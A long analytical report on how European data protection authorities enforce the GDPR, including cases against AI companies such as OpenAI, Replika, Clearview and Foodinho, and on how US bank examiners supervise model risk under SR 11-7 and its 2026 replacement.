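When organisations breach the frequently fined duties, somebody notices. Saemann and colleagues identified what started the investigation in 247 cases. In 111 of these, personal data had been exposed publicly. Complaints by customers, companies and former employees account for another 106, and organisations reported their own breach in 29. These figures fit the fire-alarm theory, although they cover only 29 percent of the sample and the summaries may be more likely to include a dramatic leak than a routine inspection.

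Authorities can discover security failures more easily than failures in the other preventive duties, because the GDPR requires organisations to report many data breaches to them, normally within 72 hours. DLA Piper estimates that authorities received 443 such reports a day in the year to January 2026, up 22 percent, or about 160,000 over the year. Very few lead to a fine. Even if the true number of security fines were seven times the 97 in the tracker, fewer than one report in two hundred would have led to one. But the reports give authorities far more potential cases than they could pursue, while skipping an impact assessment triggers no similar report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting the reporting requirement to breaches that pose a high risk to individuals, which would give authorities fewer potential cases.

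In Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, more than seventy civil liberties groups, academics and privacy advocates asked Parliament in November 2025 to investigate what they called a collapse in enforcement by the UK regulator. DLA Piper agrees that the regulator does little by European standards, except that it continues to fine companies over security. In 2025 the regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita about €16 million over an attack in which hackers stole the data of millions of people. It found that Capita had not responded properly to security alerts, done enough testing or stopped the intruders from moving through its network. It also fined the software supplier Advanced and the password manager LastPass after hackers broke into their systems.

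The Capita case counts against Edelman's prediction that regulators will be satisfied with complete paperwork, because the regulator examined whether the safeguards worked. But it did so only after they had failed in public. In Germany, the federal data protection commissioner fined a telecommunications company €30 million for weak customer authentication without any complaint or reported breach, after what DLA Piper describes only as an "external communication". Authorities can evidently find and punish a dangerous weakness before anyone exploits it, but DLA Piper singles the case out as notable for that reason.

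Article 22's count may also be low because few people know the right exists. Potter and colleagues cite a large European survey in which the right to avoid automated decisions was among the least known, along with the right to move one's data to another company. The rights to access, erasure and objection, which account for most of the fines over individual rights, were relatively well known.

Authorities may also penalise automated decisions under articles other than Article 22. When Dutch consumers complained that companies had refused them credit or demanded large deposits without explanation, the authority traced the problem to a credit reference agency's scores. It fined the agency €2.7 million, and DLA Piper describes the breaches as the lack of a legal basis and the failure to inform people. An authority has good reason to choose those grounds, because the organisation has to show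 that it had a legal basis, whereas under Article 22 the authority may have to establish how much a human took part in the decision. If this is common, a count of Article 22 fines understates how often authorities act against automated decisions.

The duty to appoint a data protection officer fits the visibility explanation badly. An organisation that must appoint one also has to publish the officer's contact details and send them to the authority, so the authority could find missing officers by checking its own files. Yet fines for breaching this duty are very rare. Saemann and colleagues counted eight, including cases where an organisation had no system for managing data protection. Perhaps nearly everyone complies, or a reminder is enough to fix the problem.

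The counts for Articles 25 and 35 date from 2021, when the tracker held about a third of the fines it holds now. Impact assessments have since come under more scrutiny, according to CMS, which reports substantial fines for sports organisations and other large associations that used biometric systems without a proper assessment or legal basis. It also highlights a case over facial recognition at Aena, the Spanish airport operator. DLA Piper expects missing or poor assessments to become an enforcement priority in 2026 and to count as an aggravating factor when authorities set fines for other violations.

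### From complaint to fine

Even a reported violation will probably not end in a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates from official statistics that authorities imposed a fine in 1.3 percent of their cases between 2018 and 2023, counting both complaints and investigations they opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest share, at 6.84 percent, and the Netherlands had the lowest, at 0.03 percent. The share was 0.10 percent in France and 0.26 percent in Ireland.

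noyb is an advocacy group that brings complaints against large companies, so it has an interest in showing that authorities do too little. The 1.3 percent is not a measure of unpunished breaches. Some complaints are mistaken, some fall outside the law, and others end when the company finally answers the person who complained. noyb says that in its own experience most cases drag on for years before a settlement or a dismissal. It contrasts Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022 with 3.7 million speeding tickets, but a speed camera detects the offence, measures it and identifies the car within a second. The comparison says more about the cost of detection than about the will to enforce.

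The share of complaints that lead to fines seems to be falling in Spain. In 2022 its authority received 15,128 complaints, and the number of fines it imposed was 2.5 percent of that total. Captain Compliance's *Enforcement Trends in European Data Protection* (2026) reports that by 2025 complaints had doubled to 30,931, while 326 proceedings ended in fines, or about 1.1 percent of the number of complaints. These percentages are approximate because fines often concern complaints from an earlier year. Other authorities are under similar pressure. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* reports that 2025 was a record year for many of them.

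Complaints also influence the work that authorities choose for themselves. Each year the EDPB coordinates a joint action in which national authorities examine how organisations handle one duty. The 2025 action covered the right to erasure, and 764 organisations responded to questions from 32 authorities. The EDPB says it chose this right because people use it often and authorities frequently receive complaints about it. The 2024 action covered the right of access, and the 2026 action covers the duty to inform people. All three actions concern duties that already produce complaints, although the programme could have been used to look for breaches that the public can't see.

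Organised complainants have had an outsized effect on fines. noyb attributes €1.69 billion, or nearly 40 percent, of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023 to its own litigation. Most of that came from two cases against Meta, in which the Irish authority imposed the fines only after the dispute had gone to the EDPB. Enforcing a duty may therefore take both a person who can see the breach and an organisation with the lawyers and patience to pursue a complaint for years.

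### National differences and budgets

Authorities working under the same regulation use fines in completely different ways, as the EDPB figures for 2025 make plain.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.47 million | €865 |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
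| Romania | 102 | €0.44 million | €4,300 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €133 million |
| Sweden | 3 | €0.02 million | €7,800 |

Ireland and France imposed 4 percent of the fines, but these made up 88 percent of the total amount. Ireland's total comes almost entirely from the TikTok case. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish authority their lead regulator. Spain's authority handles many ordinary disputes and has fined one telecommunications company more than eighty times, which suggests that the company treats the fines as a cost of doing business. Spain also imposed 219 of the 360 fines on private individuals and associations in the tracker by March 2025. Nearly half of those 360 fines were for illegal video surveillance, which neighbours can photograph as evidence.

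Legal structure also affects fines. Denmark's authority can't impose them and has to recommend them to the courts, which decided on two in 2025. The official figures also contain apparent inconsistencies. The EDPB gives the 2025 total as €1.146 billion in its text and €1.161 billion in its table. The Dutch entry of €1.2 million is lower than the single fine on the credit agency, possibly because the original decision in that case dates from 2023.

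Authorities often say they need more money to decide cases faster, but noyb disputes this, pointing out that some budgets grew by as much as 130 percent between 2020 and 2024. The Dutch authority's budget rose by 62 percent without a significant rise in fines, and in 2023 the authority spent almost €37 million and imposed €1.98 million in fines. The choice of 2023 favours noyb's argument, because in July 2024 the same authority fined Uber €290 million, nearly eight times its 2023 budget. Large investigations take years, so comparing one year's budget with the same year's fines can't settle the argument.

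How data protection authorities spend their budgets may matter more than the size of those budgets. Ruohonen and Hjerppe noted in 2020 that most of the authorities' staff had backgrounds in law and administration, and that the authorities apparently lacked engineers. They also noted that the European Commission's review of the GDPR that year had called for better human, technical and financial resources. An authority staffed mostly by lawyers will find it easier to judge a consent form than a security design or an algorithm. The EDPB has tried to compensate by sharing expertise. It pays outside specialists to write reports and build tools, including one on detecting bias in algorithms. In October 2025 it also provided useful training in AI auditing, but only to 50 people from 24 countries, or about two per country.

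### Orders instead of fines

A low number of fines can also mean that an authority prefers its other powers. The EDPB's national figures on corrective measures cover fines alone, so reprimands and orders appear only as selected examples. Two of these cases ended without a fine. Austria's authority responded to a complaint about Microsoft's software for schools by ordering access to the personal data, better information for users and the deletion of unnecessary cookies. Belgium's authority reprimanded Google for refusing to remove two links to outdated allegations from its search results.

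Regulators often issue orders along with fines, and the orders can burden a company more. When a Belgian data broker couldn't show that people had consented to the resale of their data, the authority fined it only €40,000 but also ordered it to erase the data it had no legal basis to hold and to inform the buyers. The broker has appealed. Ireland gave TikTok six months to make its processing comply with the law and ordered it to stop transferring data to China if it missed that deadline.

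The count of fines could mislead most in Sweden. Its authority tends to advise, reprimand or warn before it fines anyone, according to CMS, and its three fines in 2025 came to €23,350 in total. This resembles the approach Ayres and Braithwaite describe, but the number of fines isn't enough to tell whether the authority escalates when an organisation ignores a warning. An order to stop using personal data can be worse than any of these fines for a company whose product relies on it. CMS makes that point about Italy, whose authority temporarily restricted a generative AI service.

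## Data protection cases against AI systems

Case files show more fully than counts do what authorities object to in an AI system. Italy's case against OpenAI over ChatGPT is the most useful starting point because both the data protection authority and the court that overruled it explained their reasons at length.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. The Italian data protection authority (the Garante) learned of the bug from the press and opened a case on its own initiative, according to the decision that closed the case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

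Ten days after the bug, the authority temporarily barred OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. By then the bug was a minor part of the case. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, gave inaccurate answers about real people and did not check whether users were children. In April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine measures, including a proper privacy notice, a tool for objecting to data use, an age check and an information campaign in the Italian media. The authority kept the ban in place until OpenAI accepted conditions, even though Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, had called it disproportionate. This counts against the prediction that regulators favour politically safe cases.

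In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of its turnover in 2023.

| Breach | GDPR articles | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No proven legal basis, poor privacy notice, no age check | 5, 6, 12, 13, 24, 25 | €9 million |
| Disobeying the order to run a media campaign | 83(5)(e) | €5.68 million |
| Not reporting the data breach to the Italian authority | 33 | €0.32 million |

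About 2 percent of Italy's fine against OpenAI was for the incident that opened the case. OpenAI had reported the incident after three days, but it reported to Ireland's authority, one day before setting up an Irish subsidiary. More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's media campaign. The company had placed notices in two newspapers and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer without first agreeing the content with the Italian authority.

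The authority used the dates on OpenAI's documents to prove the lack of a legal basis. The GDPR requires an organisation to identify its legal basis before it starts using the data, and to be able to prove that it did. OpenAI produced an impact assessment first drafted in February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch, and an undated assessment of its "legitimate interests". The authority could therefore fine the company without settling the much harder question of whether anyone may train a model on personal data collected from the web. It did not charge OpenAI under Article 35, although the date of the first draft suggests that the impact assessment was late.

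The authority worried that ChatGPT might give children answers unsuited to their age. OpenAI described its filters, its classifiers for harmful content and the experts it had asked to test its models. The authority based its finding on the missing age check and did not assess whether those safeguards worked. It also left the accuracy charge undecided. OpenAI was still changing its methods for reducing false answers, so the authority classed the breach as continuing and sent that part of the file to Ireland, whose data protection authority had since become OpenAI's lead regulator.

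### How the fine fell

OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days. It appealed instead, and provided a €15 million guarantee so that it would not have to pay during the appeal. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The court annulled the fine because Ireland's data protection authority had taken over as lead authority before the Garante imposed it. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as the company's EU establishment in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought formal charges and almost nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before February 2024. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves to the new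 lead authority unless a final decision already exists. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to examine the breach before knowing which authority was competent. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that other authorities with open cases against OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

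Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland can now punish the same conduct. The law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes that the Irish authority will deal with it. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can, because OpenAI had no Irish establishment at the time. If the commentary is right, a company can launch a product in Europe with no office there and set up a subsidiary when it is about to be fined, and no authority could then punish the launch. The commentary's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that about a dozen authorities are investigating in parallel. The 2019 opinion supports the law firm's view, because under it the lead authority should continue the case it receives. But the Rome court did not need to decide what Ireland may punish, so the question is open.

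The ruling affects emergency powers much less. An authority can still impose urgent temporary measures on a company that another country supervises, so a ban like the one in March 2023 would remain possible, even though the fine that followed it was overturned.

The case also shows how a database of fines can mislead. In July 2026 the GDPR Enforcement Tracker still ranked the annulled fine 38th out of 3,051. Its entry cites Article 32, on security, which was not among the charges. The mistake seems to come from the Garante, whose closing order cites Article 32 although its reasoning concerns Article 33, on reporting data breaches. The Garante has since taken the decision off its website, describing the removal as temporary.

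### Companion chatbots

In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka, the American maker of Replika, €5 million. Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. The fine seems to conflict with the claim in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the OpenAI fine is the only one ever imposed on the launch of a generative AI service. The Garante had blocked Replika in February 2023, after press reports and its own tests found that the chatbot gave children sexually inappropriate replies. It later fined Luka for lacking a legal basis, giving an inadequate privacy notice and having no age check. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model.

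In July 2026 the same authority fined the company behind Character.AI, where users create and talk to virtual characters, only €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists the failings as a deficient privacy notice, weak protection of minors, problems with age checks, and delays in completing an impact assessment and appointing an EU representative. The authority opened this case on its own initiative too. Unlike in the OpenAI case, it penalised a late impact assessment, so its approach to Article 35 may be getting stricter.

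A British case suggests that an authority can also judge what an impact assessment contains. In October 2023 the UK regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap, which had added a chatbot called My AI to its app Snapchat. The regulator believed that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, particularly children. Snap wrote a fuller assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case without a penalty. The case came closer to enforcing a preventive duty than most cases that ended in a fine.

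### Clearview and the collection of fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from the web and social media. Police forces upload a picture of a face, and Clearview's software finds other pictures of the same person. Five European authorities fined the company, four of them in the EU.

| Authority | Year | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Order to delete data on people in Italy |
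| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Order to delete data on people in Greece |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | One tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023; a higher one reversed that ruling in 2025 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview did not object in time and lost its right to appeal |

In every case, the main ground was that Clearview had no legal basis for turning people's faces into searchable biometric data. The EU authorities added that it had failed to inform people and had mishandled their requests for access.

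The four EU authorities have demanded about €96 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. The company has no office in the EU and disputes that EU law applies to it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it would look into holding the directors personally responsible, since earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, arguing that data protection authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions. As Becker's model implies, a higher maximum fine would do little to deter a company that doesn't expect to pay.

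Companies with large European offices are easier for regulators to reach, but they have hardly paid their fines either. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than half a percent. An Irish fine becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it, and companies can delay that for years by appealing. They may eventually pay most of the money, but they can keep earning from their products in the meantime.

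### Foodinho and SCHUFA

Unlike these cases, two others depended on Article 22, the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions. One was about delivery riders and the other about credit scores.

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, used software that scored riders on factors such as customer feedback and how much they worked at busy times. Riders with higher scores could choose their shifts first. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, inspected the company in 2019 and fined it €2.6 million in 2021. It held that Foodinho had broken Article 22 of the GDPR because riders could not give their side, contest the system's decisions or ask a person to review them. It also found that the company had not given riders adequate information or carried out an impact assessment, and that it had security failings. The Garante ordered Foodinho to check regularly that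 its algorithms gave correct results and to prevent customer ratings from leading to discrimination.

A court in Milan annulled Foodinho's fine, but Italy's highest court overturned that ruling in September 2023. According to ADVANT Nctm, the highest court held that the Garante may fine an Italian company that makes its own decisions about personal data. Having a Spanish parent therefore did not protect Foodinho the way having an Irish subsidiary protected OpenAI.

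The authority investigated Foodinho again after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in 2022 and the system automatically deactivated his account. In November 2024 it fined the company a further €5 million. It again found a breach of Article 22, because software could block riders or assign their orders without any proper way to obtain human review. It also banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identity. The repeated breach suggests that the earlier €2.6 million fine and order were not enough to make Foodinho comply.

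SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit reference agency, gives lenders a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. The applicant complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and sued the authority when it declined to act. The German court hearing the case asked the EU Court of Justice whether a score can itself be an automated decision.

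SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision and the agency only supplied information. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the bank would have to explain a score it had not calculated, while the agency that understood the score would have no duty to them under Article 22. The Court also treated Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions, so a company must comply even if nobody has invoked the right.

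The SCHUFA ruling brought a whole industry under a duty that authorities rarely enforce. It came about because an applicant took a regulator to court, and in that respect it resembles the Meta cases that noyb pursued for years.

### Grok

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that in January 2026 users discovered that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, could turn ordinary photographs into sexualised images of real people without their consent, reportedly including children. The British regulator announced an investigation, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) followed in February. The Irish inquiry covers the general principles, the legal basis, data protection by design and the impact assessment. The last two are preventive duties, and the Commission has put them at the centre of a case about harm from an AI system, but only after the harm had happened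 and been in the news for weeks.

The Irish authority had opened another inquiry in April 2025, into X's use of public posts to train Grok. Informal requests have sometimes brought quicker results. In November 2026, after a request from the authority, X confirmed that it had stopped training AI models on information about other people gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reports this, citing POLITICO.

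Such contacts are a regular part of the authority's work. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its continued work with other European authorities to regulate how the large technology companies in Ireland train generative models. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI since 2021, gives about seven pages to legal basis and one to automated decisions. It has sections on transparency, the right to object, collecting no more data than necessary, and children, but none on accuracy or security. Page counts are a crude measure, but these match the pattern of charges in the published cases.

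### The charges compared

The table covers the breaches that authorities found or are investigating. A dash means no separate charge is known. SCHUFA is absent because no authority charged it in that case.

| | OpenAI | Replika | Clearview | Foodinho | Character.AI | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the case | Bug exposing chats | Replies unsuitable for children | Face database | Inspection; later a rider's death | Authority's own initiative | Sexualised images |
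| Legal basis | Found | Found | Found, main ground | Found in 2024 | — | Under inquiry |
| Transparency | Found, main ground | Found | Found | Found | Found | — |
| Children | No age check | No age check | — | — | Weak protection | — |
| Accuracy | Left undecided | — | — | Order to check results | — | — |
| Security | Unreported breach only | — | — | Found | — | — |
| Automated decisions | — | — | — | Found, main ground | — | — |
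| Impact assessment | — | — | — | Found missing | Found late | Under inquiry |

The Garante's case against OpenAI began with the bug. The authority then added the three linked breaches behind the €9 million, and it named transparency as the most serious of them. Its Replika case began with the danger to children, and it added legal basis and transparency. In the Clearview cases, by contrast, the main charge concerned the practice that had caused the complaints.

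One reading of the table is that authorities apply familiar duties to new technology because breaches are fairly easy to prove. A privacy notice is public, an age check either exists or doesn't, and the company has to prove its own legal basis. The chatbot cases fit this reading very well. The Foodinho case fits it less well, since the authority relied mainly on a rarely used article and had to study how the software ranked riders. Even so, once inspectors understood the system, the breach was fairly simple to prove because the company had no procedure for riders to contest a decision.

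The SCHUFA ruling makes Article 22 easier to enforce. An authority can now act against the company that calculates a score if it can show that lenders usually follow the score, and loan records may be enough to show this. If Article 22 cases have been rare because they were hard to prove, they should become more common in credit scoring and in similar fields such as tenant screening. They would probably remain rare for chatbots, because answering a question is seldom a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

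A less charitable reading is that authorities avoid judging whether a system is safe. The OpenAI decision is the best evidence for this. The authority fined the company for a missing age check without testing what ChatGPT told children, and it left the question of accuracy to Ireland's regulator. Jurisdiction is a reasonable explanation for leaving accuracy to Ireland, but not for the lack of testing.

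Foodinho partly counts against this reading. The Garante issued orders about both the accuracy and the fairness of the ratings, but it left the checking to the company and set no standard for how accurate they had to be. In SCHUFA, the Court pointed to safeguards that include sound mathematical and statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors, so an authority that applies Article 22 has legal grounds to ask whether a score is reliable. Four Canadian authorities also included accuracy among the seven issues in their joint investigation of ChatGPT, which concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken privacy laws, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026).

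The stronger objection is that the GDPR contains no general duty to make an AI system safe. It protects people with respect to their personal data, so an authority could not use it to fine a developer merely because a model gave instructions for making a weapon. The absence of such dangers from these decisions is therefore not evidence of reluctance. That evidence would have to come from a case in which the law required a company to control a risk and the authority checked only the company's paperwork. The Grok inquiry could become such a case. If X can produce an impact assessment for its image generator, the Irish authority would have to decide whether the assessment dealt properly with an obvious misuse.

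## Bank supervision of models, from the 2011 guidance to its 2026 replacement

American bank examiners can check whether a model works before it has harmed anyone, and they don't need a complaint to start. They visit banks regularly, read the documents behind a model and question the people who built it. Their work therefore closely resembles enforcing the preventive duties in AI law, although their main concern is the safety of the bank and its depositors. Most of what they find is confidential, so the public record is largely a few orders and the files released after banks failed.

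### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, defines a model as a method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. *Model risk* is the potential for harm when a bank bases decisions on estimates that are wrong or misused. For example, a formula that predicts mortgage defaults may contain a coding error, or it may be correct but give misleading estimates when a bank applies it to a kind of loan its developers never studied.

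Under the guidance, developers should state what a model is for, explain the theory behind it and show that their data suit it. They should test it with extreme inputs and in unusual market conditions to find where it becomes unreliable. People who did not build the model then *validate* it. They check that its concept is sound, monitor it while the bank uses it, and compare its predictions with what happened.

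That last comparison can be fairly exact. Banks often measure trading risk by *value at risk*, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If losses should exceed that figure on 1 percent of days, a bank should see two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. If it sees ten, the model is almost certainly wrong. A correct model would produce ten or more in fewer than one year in 3,000, provided that one such loss doesn't make another more likely the next day.

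The guidance's main principle is "effective challenge", meaning that informed, objective people criticise a model and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that this requires incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk has little incentive to find fault with its model, and one whom managers can ignore has no influence. The agencies also warned that a model's users seldom question results that favour them.

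Banks were also expected to keep an inventory of their models, so that managers and examiners knew which models there were to check. The board and senior managers had oversight duties, and internal auditors had to check that the whole arrangement worked. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks spent heavily on compliance, particularly on regular validation, documentation and separate departments for model risk.

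### From an examiner's finding to a public order

Banks spent this money following guidance that was not binding law. Examiners could still enforce much of it, because federal law lets bank regulators act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" and doesn't define the term. Some courts have used a definition that John Horne, a federal banking official, gave Congress in 1966. It covers conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could lead to abnormal risk or loss. An examiner could treat the guidance as a description of prudent operation, so a bank that ignored it risked a finding that its conduct was unsafe.

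Most cases start and end with a matter requiring attention. In a new rule on these findings, published in the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) trace the practice to at least 1951, when instructions told national bank examiners that the page on matters requiring attention was among the most important in their reports. If a bank doesn't fix the problem, regulators can negotiate an informal agreement, which usually stays confidential, or issue a public cease-and-desist order. They can also fine the bank, and the FDIC can end its deposit insurance, without which few banks could survive.

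Examiners seldom need these powers, because they also rate banks. The ratings, known as CAMELS, cover capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A banking group with a poor management rating can lose its "well managed" status, which it needs for some lines of business and for faster approval of applications. Ignoring an examiner can therefore do a bank considerable harm, even if nobody ever fines it. The arrangement fits Ayres and Braithwaite's account of persuasion backed by a credible threat.

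Regulators have practical reasons for keeping findings secret. A published finding that a bank was short of cash could start a run on it, and bankers may be more open with an examiner who won't publish what they tell her. According to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026), the OCC proposed in August 2026 to define "confidential supervisory information" to include examination reports, supervisory correspondence and internal memoranda. The OCC and the FDIC have proposed to allow some disclosures without prior approval.

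Some people who want lighter supervision also object to the secrecy. One commenter on the new rule complained that the wide use of findings had moved decisions from public rulemaking into the private supervision of individual banks. A bank that thinks its examiner is unreasonable can't easily compare its treatment with a competitor's, and neither can outsiders who think the examiner is too lenient.

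### JPMorgan and the London Whale

The best-known public case about models began less than a year after SR 11-7. In early 2012, traders at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the "London Whale". The bank lost more than $6 billion on them.

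In January 2012 the office had adopted a new value-at-risk model, which cut its reported risk by about half. The bank's investigation later found that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake halved the measured volatility. JPMorgan's model review group had approved the new model.

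The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued public cease-and-desist orders in January 2013. The OCC found faults in the bank's risk management, trade valuation, model development and use, internal audit, and oversight of the trading. The orders required improvements and carried no fine. In September 2013 the OCC fined the bank $300 million and the Federal Reserve fined it $200 million, as part of settlements with four regulators totaling about $920 million.

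The case shows that a faulty model can lead to the most severe enforcement actions, but the orders came after the press had reported the trades and the bank had lost the money. The fines also covered several failures at once, so they don't show how much of the penalty was for bad modelling. Other public orders combine failures in the same way. Some orders over money laundering, for example, require a bank to have its transaction-monitoring software validated, although the main charge is that the bank let suspicious payments through. A count of orders that mention models would include many cases in which the model was a side issue.

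JPMorgan's reviewers illustrate what Edelman's theory predicts. The bank had the review group that the guidance called for, but it did not stop a model with an arithmetic error that favoured the model's users. As in the Capita case, regulators looked beyond the paperwork only after the controls had failed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors found serious faults at Silicon Valley Bank while there was still time to act. The bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had put a large part of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose steeply in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

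In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published an unusually frank review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, along with many confidential documents. The review, led by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, found that examiners had noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. That finding concerned the unreliable models the bank used to simulate the effect of interest rates. Examiners also planned to lower the bank's rating for market risk, but it failed before they did so.

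Escalation was slow in other areas too. Examiners criticised the bank's liquidity management in November 2021. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its management rating and began to draft an informal agreement requiring improvements. The draft was still unfinished when the bank failed more than seven months later. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers.

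The bank had also changed a model when it disliked the result. Its calculations showed that higher interest rates would hurt it by more than its internal limits allowed. In April 2022 it changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which reduced the measured risk, but it did not change its bond holdings. A model change at JPMorgan had also lowered the reported risk without removing the real danger. An examiner can detect this by asking why a bank changed its assumptions and who approved the change, the kind of questions SR 11-7 was written to prompt.

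Barr's review partly blamed a change in supervisory culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr's explanation deserves some caution because he took office only in July 2022 and was partly judging his predecessor's policies, but the dates of the findings don't depend on his explanation.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded in 2023 that regulators had not escalated in time at either Silicon Valley Bank or Signature Bank, which failed two days later. In 2024 it recommended that the Federal Reserve write clearer and more specific procedures on when examiners should escalate. Vague procedures let an examiner keep sending letters, each of which may seem reasonable at the time, when she could have asked for an order.

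### What examination files can show

A count of fines and public orders in February 2023 would have shown no sign of trouble at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's confidential supervisory file contained 31 open findings, with the date of each, the bank's promises and the examiners' opinion of its progress. Such a file can show whether a regulator noticed a breach, how long it waited and what it did when the bank was slow to respond, while a fine shows only how the case ended.

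Examination files could also supply some of the figures that a count of fines leaves out. Examiners visit banks that nobody has complained about, so the share of inspected models with serious faults would fairly estimate how common such faults are. Researchers could then calculate what share of those faults banks fixed within a year, and how often examiners escalated when a bank didn't. Nobody can make these calculations for GDPR impact assessments.

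The public sees only fragments of this information. The Federal Reserve publishes totals of outstanding findings without naming the banks, and totals don't show whether a repair worked. Complete files tend to come out after a disaster, so the public record is biased toward failures. If an examiner persuades a bank to replace a bad model and no disaster follows, the success stays secret. The Silicon Valley Bank case shows that supervisors can see a danger and still act too slowly, but not how often they do.

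### The replacement of SR 11-7

The agencies had begun to relax the guidance before they replaced it. In 2025 the OCC told community banks in Bulletin 2025-26 that the guidance did not require annual model validation. On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies withdrew SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change to national banks, also withdrew an examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

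The table draws on Orrick and the texts of the two documents.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it matters to most | $1 billion or more in assets | Over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any method that turns data into quantitative estimates by applying theories and assumptions | Only "complex" methods, leaving out simple arithmetic and rule-based software |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
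| Comparison with outcomes | Detailed advice on particular tests | Kept, with the method left to the bank |
| Board and audit | Detailed duties and an annual review of policies | Clear roles and accountability |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The 2026 guidance keeps much of the 2011 approach. Banks should still validate most models before using them, but if an urgent business need leads a bank to use a model before validation, it should consider limiting that use. The guidance also retains effective challenge, and reviewers still need enough independence to be objective.

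The greater change is in enforcement. In the letter issuing the new guidance, the Federal Reserve promises that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" unless poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. This changes little formally, since the old guidance wasn't binding either, but an examiner could once point to a missing validation and ask the bank to do one. Now the examiner has to explain what harm the missing validation could cause.

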